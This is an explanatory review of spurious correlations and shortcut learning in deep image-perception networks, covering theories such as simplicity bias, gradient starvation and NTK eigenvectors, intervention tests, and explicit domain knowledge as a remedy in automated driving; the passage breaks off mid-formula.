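# Spurious correlations in deep perception networks, and explicit domain knowledge as a remedy

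## What is a spurious correlation in a perception network, and why turn to explicit knowledge?

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in a model's training data but not in the conditions where people later use the model. Perception networks, the deep neural networks that turn camera images into descriptions of a scene, can easily pick up such links because they learn from examples and nobody tells them which parts of an image matter. A network that labels street scenes might learn to recognise a pavement partly by the cars parked beside it, a rule that works in a city where cars line every kerb but fails on an empty street. Some researchers propose to counter such false rules with explicit knowledge about the world, such as how large a vehicle can be, where pedestrians walk, and what drivers do at a red light. Much of that work concerns automated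 driving.

### Learning from annotated road images

Cityscapes is a typical training dataset. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded streets from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Annotators outlined everything visible in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image on average, including quality control. The team recorded in spring, summer and autumn, and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow.

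The annotations assign every pixel to one of 30 classes, such as road, pavement or person, of which 19 count in the benchmark. Predicting these classes for a new image is the task of semantic segmentation. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which for one class is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly gives to the class, FP those it wrongly gives to it, and FN those it misses. A network that marks 100 pixels as pavement, 80 of them rightly, and overlooks another 20 scores 80/120, or 67 percent. Averaging over classes gives the mean IoU, or mIoU. A constant guess that ignores the image and always outputs the commonest class at each pixel position reaches about 10 percent on Cityscapes. The best network in the 2016 paper reached 67.1. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) lists 86.7 for a segmentation decoder on top of DINOv3, a large pretrained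 image model. Labels still matter in such systems: *DINOv3* (2025) describes freezing the pretrained model and training the decoder on annotated images.

Training itself is a search for a function f that makes few errors. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on the difference between the prediction f(x) for an image x and the annotated answer y. Developers would like to minimise the expected risk, the average loss over the whole distribution P of images and answers that the network will meet:

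R(f) = ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) dP(x, y)

Nobody knows P. So, as Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, set out, standard training minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimisation. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) states that for it to work, the examples must be independent draws from the same distribution that the network meets in use, and their number must grow without limit. In practice neither condition holds. More recordings help with the shortage of examples, but another thousand dry-weather images from German cities still don't show snow, or towns with different parking habits. The formula also has no term for how the network arrives at an answer, so a pavement pixel that the network gets right because of a parked car lowers the loss as much as one it gets right because of the kerb.

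### When a correlation counts as spurious

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, define the term by comparing the training data with the data in use. They divide the content of an image into core features, which determine the label wherever the network runs, and attributes, which do not. Write c for the core features, a for an attribute and y for the label. Their decomposition, slightly rearranged, is

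P(y | c, a) = P(y | c) × P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)

The fraction on the right measures how much the attribute should change a prediction already based on the core features. The correlation is spurious if P(a | y, c) is much larger than P(a | c) in training but equal to it in use.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a grey paved strip has a 20 percent chance of being pavement, judging by its texture and edge. In the training city, cars are parked beside 90 percent of such strips that are pavement and 10 percent of those that are not, or 26 percent of all the strips. Seeing a parked car therefore multiplies the 20 percent by 0.90/0.26, which correctly raises the estimate to 69 percent in that city. In another town, cars are parked beside half of the strips of either kind, so the ratio is 0.50/0.50 and the correct estimate stays at 20 percent. The network still outputs 69 percent there because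 training fitted it to the first city's parking pattern.

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish spurious correlations, which are a property of the data, from shortcuts, which appear only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. A dataset can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given network ignores. They also trace the correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, but a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. Others come from collecting the data, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task, since the water is relevant evidence for someone who wants to sort birds by habitat.

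Definitions of a spurious correlation differ somewhat. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, require the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a cue can track the label perfectly throughout a dataset and still be spurious. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 machine-learning papers closely and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a cue was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it could do harm. These questions can have different answers. For example, moonlight and tidal range are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. The link between them is non-causal, yet a model that predicted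 the tides from the brightness of the night would do fairly well. Comparing training with use is a test of generalisation, so under that test moonlight counts as a sound cue.

### Context as evidence

A parked car is therefore not a bad cue in itself. A delivery robot loses nothing by relying on parked cars if it never leaves a district where they line every kerb.

An object's context, meaning everything else in the image, often carries real information. *Context in object detection* (2025) gives the example of a partly hidden object, which people identify from its surroundings. But context can also hinder recognition. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) reports that people recognised objects, especially small ones, better in a normal setting than without context, but found small objects in positions that defied gravity slightly harder to recognise than objects without context.

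Networks similarly depend on background, which helps them in usual settings and hurts them in unusual ones. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 image classifiers in *How Far Is Too Far?* and found that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Given only the background, six representative models still identified the correct class 13.3 percent of the time, on a task with about a thousand classes. When the researchers pasted objects onto other backgrounds, accuracy fell by a further 9 to 19 points from the most closely related scenes to the least related ones.

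Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as spurious. Background may be critical, helpful, uninformative or misleading. For example, the people beside a dog in a photograph may be the only usable evidence of who owns it. They cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds identified nearly 75 percent of the images that a foreground-only classifier had got wrong. A remedy that makes a network ignore all context would lose this useful information. Developers need a way to give the network information about which contextual cues will remain reliable, and the training data cannot supply it if the cue and the label always appear together.

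### The argument for explicit knowledge

In *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, Adilova, Schulz and colleagues (2021) at the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the carmaker Volkswagen observe that a network's mistakes in road scenes are usually obvious to a human viewer. People check a scene against many intuitive rules drawn from knowledge and experience. A network has to learn those rules implicitly from annotations, which takes large amounts of labelled data and risks adopting spurious correlations. The researchers therefore consider building scene knowledge into training or inference (when a trained network makes predictions) a viable approach. The Lamarr Institute's plain-language version, *Plants don’t walk on the street*, uses the phrase "false correlations" and gives the sample rule that an object standing on a pedestrian path near traffic lights is a pedestrian.

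The relevant knowledge, in their account, ranges over three areas:

- **Scene geometry.** A vehicle has a limited range of sizes, which constrains the box that a detector may draw around it.
- **Common knowledge.** Plants do not walk, and German traffic signs come in a few official colour combinations.
- **Rules of human behaviour.** Drivers stop at a red light, and a pedestrian tends to keep a steady pace.

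The argument contains three claims that need separate support: that networks really do adopt false rules, that explicit knowledge would exclude them, and that people can write the knowledge down. The 2021 paper mentions the danger of false rules but gives no example. The claim that people can write the knowledge down has better support, at least in part. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey work that translates safe following distances, overtaking restrictions and right of way into formal logic. They also call encoding an entire traffic code arduous, and note that researchers often start with a subset such as motorway driving. Everyday knowledge also has exceptions. Something on a zebra crossing near a traffic sign is probably a person, but it could be a dog or an obstacle from a building site. Adilova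 and colleagues deal with this by giving statements soft truth values, which are degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

It is much less clear whether the knowledge would exclude the false rules. Knowledge that does not come from the training set need not inherit that set's gaps. Adilova and colleagues give the example of a road sign that warns of children: a written rule could raise the probability that a nearby figure is a child, even if such scenes are too rare to learn from. But adding the rule that a pavement runs alongside a road would not correct the network that finds pavements by their parked cars. Parked cars also stand alongside roads, so the network's predictions would mostly satisfy the new rule. One of the sample rules, "Near traffic lights, therefore a pedestrian", is itself a contextual cue. It may be easier to inspect because a person wrote it down, but it can fail in a new place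 just like a cue that a network found for itself.

### Where knowledge can enter

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, use their title phrase for learning from both data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge exists separately from the data and developers integrate it explicitly. Their survey of the field distinguishes four entry points, which they call the training data, the hypothesis set, the learning algorithm and the final hypothesis. For a perception network these come down to the data, the architecture, the loss and the inference step.

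| Entry point | What developers do | Road example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples that embody the knowledge | Simulated city scenes in weather that the recordings lack |
| Architecture | Restrict the functions that the network can represent | Convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image |
| Loss | Penalise predictions that contradict the knowledge | A penalty on vehicle boxes of impossible size |
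| Inference | Check or correct finished predictions | A warning when the output puts a plant in the middle of a lane |

The loss is the easiest of these to write as a formula. In the version that von Rueden and colleagues give, training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

λ₁ Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ₂ C(f) + λ₃ L_k(f(xᵢ), xᵢ)

L is the ordinary loss on the labels, C penalises needless complexity, and L_k measures how badly a prediction violates the knowledge. The weights λ set the relative importance of these terms. L_k does not contain the label y, so it also works on unannotated images. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the extra term favours tracker predictions where a pedestrian walks at constant speed.

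The same survey cites a warning from work on medical images: if a network never violates a constraint during training, the constraint contributes a gradient of zero and so has no effect on the weight updates. As in the pavement example, a false rule whose outputs all look plausible on the training images therefore produces no penalty, however large λ₃ is.

Knowledge applied at inference can overrule the result of a false rule the network has learned, but it cannot remove the rule because it leaves the trained network unchanged. Adilova and colleagues took this approach, feeding the network's scores into a separate system of soft rules. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about driving scenes by running exact operations on a graph of scene facts, and passes the questions it cannot resolve to a language model. Its accuracy gains were measured on ten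 scenes with oracle perception, which excludes the errors of a real perception network, so they provide little evidence of how the rules would perform when perception goes wrong.

### Accuracy, consistency and the right evidence

Some researchers who add knowledge to networks report gains in accuracy. In the survey by Manas and colleagues, a method that builds knowledge-guided graphs of traffic scenes beats an ordinary network by 14.7 percent on one dataset. Others report gains in consistency, the agreement of predictions with each other or with stated rules. One method in the same survey uses a graph of which road users, places and actions belong together, and raises the semantic consistency of its predictions by up to 30 percent. Neither figure measures whether a network relies on the right evidence. The pavement network could score a high IoU on streets like those it trained on and break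 no rules while still relying heavily on the parked cars.

Measuring how much a network relies on a cue requires images in which the cue varies independently of the label. *Noise or Signal* (2020) does this for image classifiers by pasting objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from images of the same class or from images chosen at random, and subtracting the accuracy on random backgrounds from the accuracy on same-class ones. The larger the difference, the more the classifier depends on the background. An equivalent test for pavements would compare IoU on the same streets with and without parked cars. If added knowledge shrinks the difference, and not just by lowering IoU on the streets with cars, it has made the network rely less on the cars. If IoU rises equally with and without cars, the knowledge has improved something else.

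## Why does training on annotated data produce false rules?

Training on annotated data produces false rules for two main reasons. In some datasets, a spurious cue is the best available evidence for the label, so the rule that fits the data best is false. In others, the core feature determines the label perfectly, but gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, still produces a network that relies on the spurious cue. A better training procedure could in principle solve the second problem, but solving the first requires information that the training data lack.

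### When the false rule fits best

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network has to decide whether a strip beside the road is pavement, and that half of all strips are. A context cue, the parked cars, agrees with the label 95 percent of the time. A shape cue, the outline of the kerb, agrees with it 90 percent of the time. Within each class the two cues err independently of each other. Bayes' rule then gives each cue a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

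context: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The most accurate classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to pavement, subtracts the weights of those that point away from it, and labels the strip pavement if the total is positive. Because the context has a weight of 2.94 and the shape only 2.20, the classifier follows the context whenever the two disagree. They disagree on 14 percent of the strips, made up of 9.5 percent where the context is right and 4.5 percent where the shape is right.

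| Rule | Accuracy in the training town | Accuracy where parked cars are uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the training data | 95% | 50% |
| Shape alone | 90% | 90% |

Using the context raises accuracy by five percentage points in the first town and lowers it by 40 in the second. More images from the first town would not help, but better core evidence would. If the shape cue were right 96 percent of the time, its weight would be 3.18 and the best classifier would follow it instead of the context. Adding a second, independent shape cue as accurate as the existing one would also help, since the two would have a combined weight of 4.39 and outweigh the context whenever they agreed. This kind of false rule therefore probably arises most often where the core evidence is weak, as with a distant or blurred kerb.

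*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that recognised every digit would score only 75 percent. The colour of the digit matched the label in 90 percent of one part of the training data and 80 percent of the other, but in only 10 percent of the test data. A conventionally trained network scored 91.1 percent in training and 23.7 percent in the test. When trained on grey images, it scored 73.0 percent in the test.

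Three methods that counteract the colour cue reached only 70 to 72 percent accuracy in training, but 67 to 69 percent in the test. The network that failed the test fit the training data better, so anyone choosing on that basis would have picked it. The researchers used the test data to help choose each method's settings, so some of the information about colour came from outside the training set.

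### Simplicity bias

An annotator usually labels a pixel by looking at the image, so the image normally contains enough evidence to settle the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that the statistical explanation then no longer works. If the core feature determines the label, the context adds no information, and the best classifier for the training data ignores it. In the two-cue example, this would correspond to a shape cue that is always right and therefore has infinite weight. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the hair is visible, yet networks that learn to recognise blond hair also rely on the person's gender, so something in the training procedure must be responsible.

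One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a cue is by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from that cue. Fewer pieces mean a simpler cue. The simplest cue in the paper needs only one piece, a single threshold that separates the two classes. The complex cues need four or six pieces because the classes alternate along a line in five or seven bands.

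Researchers trained networks on data in which each cue could predict the label perfectly by itself. They then shuffled cues across the examples, which breaks their link with the label, and measured performance again. When they shuffled the simple cue, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex cues at once did not affect performance, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple cue. Once the researchers removed the simple cue from the data, the networks learned the complex cues and reached 100 percent accuracy with them.

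Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten zero or one on top of a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs with 95.4 percent accuracy when there was no digit to use.

In another test, the simple cue alone allowed only 95 percent accuracy, while each complex cue still allowed 100 percent. The networks followed the simple cue anyway, and their accuracy stopped at about 95 percent. This is the reverse of the two-cue example, because here the false rule is less accurate even on the training distribution.

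These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious cues in real images are the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the use of semi-artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and they give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. The hypothesis is not obviously true for road scenes. A background of water may well be simpler than the shape of a bird, but it is hard to see why a parked car should be simpler than a kerb.

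### Gradient starvation

A second mechanism does not require the shortcut to be simpler, only that the network learns it sooner. It follows from the shape of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, write the label y as +1 or −1 and the network's output as f(x). The margin m = y f(x) is positive when the answer is right, and grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's contribution to the next weight update is proportional to the slope of that loss:

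1 / (1 + e^m)

This factor is 0.5 at margin 0, 0.27 at margin 1 and 0.047 at margin 3. An example that the network gets right with a margin of 3 therefore has less than a tenth of the influence on training that it had at margin 0, whichever cue produced the right answer.

Suppose the context, a spurious cue, points to the correct label in 95 of 100 training images and to the wrong label in the other five, the minority group. All 100 images support the core feature. At the start every margin is 0, so each image has a factor of 0.5 and the combined push towards the core feature is 100 × 0.5 = 50. The network then learns the context cue until it adds 2.94 to the margin of each majority image and subtracts 2.94 from that of each minority image. The factors are now 0.05 for the majority and 0.95 for the minority, so the push towards the core feature is 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5. It has fallen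 by about four fifths before the network has learned anything about kerbs.

At this point the two groups' gradients on the context cue's weight cancel, so the weight stops growing at 2.94, the log-odds weight from the first example. Half of the remaining gradient on the core feature's weight comes from only five images.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for frequent features depriving rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues later gave it a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the data and z₂* the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

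dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

that is, if strengthening the first lowers the final response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks under cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and the data couple them.

They illustrate this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book's games, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess. In their view, the harm comes from the network's failure to learn chess, not from the arrows themselves.

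Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, penalizes the square of the network's output, which keeps margins from growing large. On CelebA, blond men make up 0.85 percent of the training images. Conventional training reached 94.6 percent accuracy on average but only 40.4 percent on blond men, the worst group. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2 percent, while average accuracy fell by three points. But the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and got 72.8 percent from conventional training on the same task, compared with 81.4 percent from spectral decoupling. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from comparison with a poorly tuned network.

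### Margins and memorised exceptions

Two analyses explain why longer training may not correct the false rule, even though the core feature still receives some gradient in the arithmetic above and the cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero.

When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent can always lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up the outputs. Over time, the rule is known to approach the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Whether the network ends up using a shortcut therefore depends on whether the shortcut lets it reach that margin with smaller weights.

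*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies deliberately easy tasks, in which a linear rule based on the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious cue is imperfect. In the simplest case, with only four distinct kinds of example, the max-margin rule ignores the spurious cue. With real images, however, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples using core features, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases. It can then keep its weights smaller by using the spurious cue for the majority and fitting core-feature weights only to the small minority group. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew.

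They also found a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a finite number of steps. In the first steps, all examples count about equally. If a spurious cue agrees with the label in a fraction p of them, the average push on its weight is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or 0.9 for a 95 percent cue. Later training corrects this, but the cue's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1 / ln t after t steps. Halving the share reached after a thousand steps would mean training for about a million.

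To isolate this effect in real networks, the researchers duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority images ten to one. The copies gave the networks nothing new to fit, so the geometry of the data stayed the same, but the networks relied more on the spurious cue.

Puli and colleagues add memorisation to the explanation. In their experiment, each example has 300 numbers. One, the core feature, equals the label. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label 90 percent of the time and is ten times as large. The other 298 are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier scored 100 percent in training but still under 40 percent in the test.

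The classifier relied on the shortcut to classify the majority examples, because an input that large needs only a small weight. It then fitted the hundred or so minority examples by their individual noise, which does not help with new examples. It correctly classified about 30 percent of the test examples where the shortcut pointed the wrong way. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin rule depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority is small, the shortcut is large and there are enough noise dimensions. This can happen even if the network has fewer weights than training examples.

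One remedy is to use losses that favour equal margins on all examples. A shortcut raises the margins of the majority and lowers those of the minority, so such a loss penalises it. In the linear task, a classifier with exactly equal margins provably uses only the core feature. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8 percent to between 75.9 and 80.5 percent, depending on the loss. This is a useful gain, but even with the best loss, about a fifth of the worst group was still misclassified.

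Spectral decoupling is one of these losses, so there are two competing explanations for why it works. Puli and colleagues note that it also works on their linear task, where an assumption behind the starvation theory does not hold. They also object that simplicity bias cannot explain why their classifier relied on one linear cue rather than another.

### A theorem for a nonlinear network

Most of the proofs so far concern linear classifiers or networks that behave like them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a nonlinear network through the whole of training. Each input consists of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is

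y = −x₁x₂

The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. These two numbers are the core signal. Together they always determine the label, but neither predicts it on its own. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It can predict the label by itself, but it equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so the minority group, where the shortcut is wrong, makes up a fraction λ of the data. All the other numbers are random.

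The network has two layers and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one random batch of examples at a time. Here, every batch contains fresh examples. The proof divides training into three phases, whose lengths depend on the learning rate η and the initial weight size θ.

Phase Ia lasts only about √(log d) / (η√d) steps. During it, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its second-layer weight, so every unit pushes the output in the direction of x₃.

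In phase Ib, which lasts about log log d / η steps, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The XOR signal also grows, and nothing suppresses it yet, but it starts out smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of the phase, the network's answer on almost any input is x₃.

Phase II takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large margins, so their gradients shrink and the shortcut grows more slowly. Growth of the XOR signal slows much more, because its rate falls exponentially as the margins rise, so the shortcut stays ahead. At the end, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for a large constant C. As d increases, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0. In one of the two regimes the theorem covers, the network has by then trained on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

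The theorem assumes a nearly perfect correlation, with λ much smaller than 1 / log d, so the minority's share of the data vanishes as d grows. Only phase II requires this assumption. If λ stays constant, the shortcut grows until the typical margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is again 2.94 for a minority of 5 percent. Beyond that point, the minority examples outweigh the majority and the shortcut shrinks, so the network can learn the signal.

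LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network does learn XOR when the minority is large enough. In their simulations with 100 inputs, some units picked up the signal after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although other units still carried the shortcut. A simulated run with a minority of 10 percent still showed strong suppression of the signal, so the network can need many counterexamples.

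Their simplified calculation for a single unit estimates the delay. The signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of counterexamples. This rate is 0.28 when counterexamples make up 5 percent of the data and 0.09 when they make up 1 percent, so the core feature would take about three times as long to catch up in the second case. There is still no full proof for constant λ.

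### Shortcuts as dominant directions of the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel gives another view of why some cues come first. For two images, the kernel is a number that measures how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. It is the inner product of the two gradients of the output with respect to the weights. For a whole training set these numbers form a matrix, and mathematicians can split that matrix into independent directions, or eigenvectors. Each direction is a pattern of outputs across the images, such as "high on every image with parked cars, low on the rest". In a very wide network trained with squared error, the error along direction i shrinks as

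e^(−ηλᵢt)

where λᵢ is now the eigenvalue of that direction, a measure of its strength. Suppose one direction has ten times the eigenvalue of another. By the time the error along the first has fallen to 1 percent, 63 percent of the error along the second remains.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts tend to lie along the directions with large eigenvalues, which a network learns first. They model the training data as clusters of images and prove, for linear networks, that bigger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. Street scenes with parked cars form a bigger cluster than street scenes without them, so the network learns their pattern first.

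They also tested ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. The labels that the shortcut would assign aligned better with the strong directions than the true labels did. But the researchers picked these shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions, so the comparison is more a check on the theory than an independent way of finding shortcuts.

Lim and colleagues dispute that margins are the whole explanation. They prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the result approaches that of training with squared error, which also produces shortcuts. This does not contradict Puli and colleagues' proof that equal margins remove the shortcut, because the two results rest on different data. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the core feature equals the label exactly. Lim and colleagues let the images scatter around the centre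 of their cluster, so a linear rule cannot give every image the same margin. When the scatter is very small, cluster size stops mattering in their model too.

For example, 45 percent of the images might be in one cluster and 5 percent in another, with the two centres in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin. If the average variance within clusters is 0.5, the formula gives the two directions final weights of 0.47 and 0.09. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98. Street photographs vary a lot, so the first case is probably more realistic. In that case, controlling margins alone is unlikely to be enough.

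Noise in the images can make a network rely more on shortcuts. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that adding random noise to coloured digits increased a network's reliance on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. They explain this by the strength β of a feature's direction relative to the noise level σ. If β is below σ, the direction is lost in the noise. If β is above σ, the squared overlap between the true direction and the one recoverable from the data is 1 − σ²/β². A shortcut at three times the noise level therefore has a squared overlap of 0.89, while a core feature at 1.2 times the noise level has only 0.31.

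### Which layers carry the shortcut

A shortcut confined to one layer of an image network would be comparatively easy to remove. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each, and trained some blocks on clean data and the others on data with a spurious cue. They then compared errors on clean test images to measure how much each block contributed to the increase in error. Most of their results concern networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

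On the bird images, ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1 percent after clean training. The rate rose to 8.5 percent when a matching background was forced on 15 of every 16 training images, and to 18.2 percent when it was forced on 127 of every 128.

No single block accounted for the failure. The networks encoded the spurious cue mostly in the blocks before the last layer, at a depth that depended on the cue and the type of network. They tended to encode a watermark in the corner of the image in early blocks, and the link between gender and hair colour in late ones. Most of what Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting the core features happened in the last layer. In the tests with the stronger correlation, training only that layer on clean data, and the earlier blocks on skewed data, removed 67 to 88 percent of the extra errors. The earlier blocks must therefore have retained most of the information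 needed for the right answer.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All these accounts are compatible with the network learning the shortcut early, after which the examples that the shortcut fits lose most of their influence. They differ on why the network learns the shortcut early. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a simpler decision boundary, Puli and colleagues to a larger signal, and Lim and colleagues to a larger share of the data. Parked cars are big and stand beside most of the pavements in the training town, so the last two explanations fit them better than the first. Several mechanisms may well operate at once. Nagarajan and colleagues, who identify two of their own, conclude that classifiers fail under spurious correlations in more than one way, even in the simplest tasks.

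Results on SGD also appear to conflict. Li and colleagues treat training images as players in a game, each of which strengthens either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. Under their assumptions, computing each update from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core feature. Smaller batches also reduced shortcut bias in their experiments. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, however, training with random batches favours the shortcut.

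The assumptions explain at least part of the difference. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume a vanishingly small minority group and need very large batches, which average out most of the randomness that Li and colleagues credit with the benefit. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains a working detector for the core feature, whereas the XOR analysis starts from random weights, and in its main case no such detector ever forms.

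The disagreement that matters most in practice is about whether the network still represents the core feature internally. The networks of Shah and colleagues gave the same outputs however the complex cues changed, which suggests that they had learned nothing about those cues, although outputs alone cannot prove it. The pretrained networks of Tsoy and Konstantinov still held most of the core information but made too little use of it. If a network already extracts the core feature, explicit knowledge would only have to change the weight that the last layer gives it; otherwise, it would have to make the network learn a feature for which the training loss provides almost no gradient.

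## What false rules have image recognition networks been caught using?

Researchers have caught networks using cars to recognize the pavements beside them and monitors to recognize nearby keyboards. The best evidence comes from intervention tests, in which a researcher changes one cue in an image, leaves the object unchanged and measures how the prediction changes. These tests can show that a network uses a cue, but not that the cue is unreliable.

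### Saliency maps

Many researchers look for false rules with saliency maps instead. A saliency map marks the pixels that seem to matter most to a prediction, often by calculating how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A bright patch on a parked car suggests that the network relies on the car, but doesn't prove it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested such maps on networks in which they had planted false rules. In one task, a network had to tell a person's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one group. To check whether the network used the tag, they added it to other images. They counted the network as relying on the tag if this switched more than 85 percent of the predictions to that age group,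 and as clean if it switched less than 10 percent.

When a network relied on the tag, its maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But the maps of clean networks scored 0.46 to 0.61, whereas unrelated photographs score below 0.005. A bright tag on the map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag. The maps also failed to show when a network relied on a blurred background. In a study with 200 participants, people who didn't know which cue to look for did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any of the three kinds of explanation tested.

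### Erasing objects from photographs

The network that finds pavements by their parked cars is real. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased one object at a time from photographs and compared a network's output before and after. They cut out each object along its annotated outline, and an inpainting network filled the hole with plausible background. They did not erase objects that covered 30 percent or more of the image, because the inpainting network struggled with large holes.

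Their first test was of a classifier that lists the objects in a photograph. It had learned from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. To test it on computer mice, the researchers made one copy of each photograph without the mouse, and several copies that kept the mouse but lacked one other object. The copy without the mouse should get the lowest mouse score. The classifier fails on a photograph if

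S(mouse erased) > min S(one other object erased)

where S is the mouse score and the minimum runs over all the copies that still show the mouse. No choice of threshold helps in that case. Wherever one draws the line between "mouse" and "no mouse", the classifier gets at least one of the copies wrong.

The mouse classifier had an average precision of 0.88 but failed the context test in more than 90 percent of cases. Average precision is high when photographs with a mouse rank above those without. A mouse usually lies near a computer, so a classifier can rank ordinary photographs well by the computer alone. In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 after the researchers erased the keyboard, but only 1.99 when they erased the monitors instead. The failure rate averaged 34 percent over all 80 classes, and 24 percent under a milder test that uses the mean score of the copies instead of the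 minimum.

For segmentation, the team used UPerNet, a strong network at the time, trained on the 140 classes of the ADE20K dataset. They measured how much a class a depends on an object b by

AR(a, b) = (images where erasing b changes the IoU of a by at least α) / (images that contain both)

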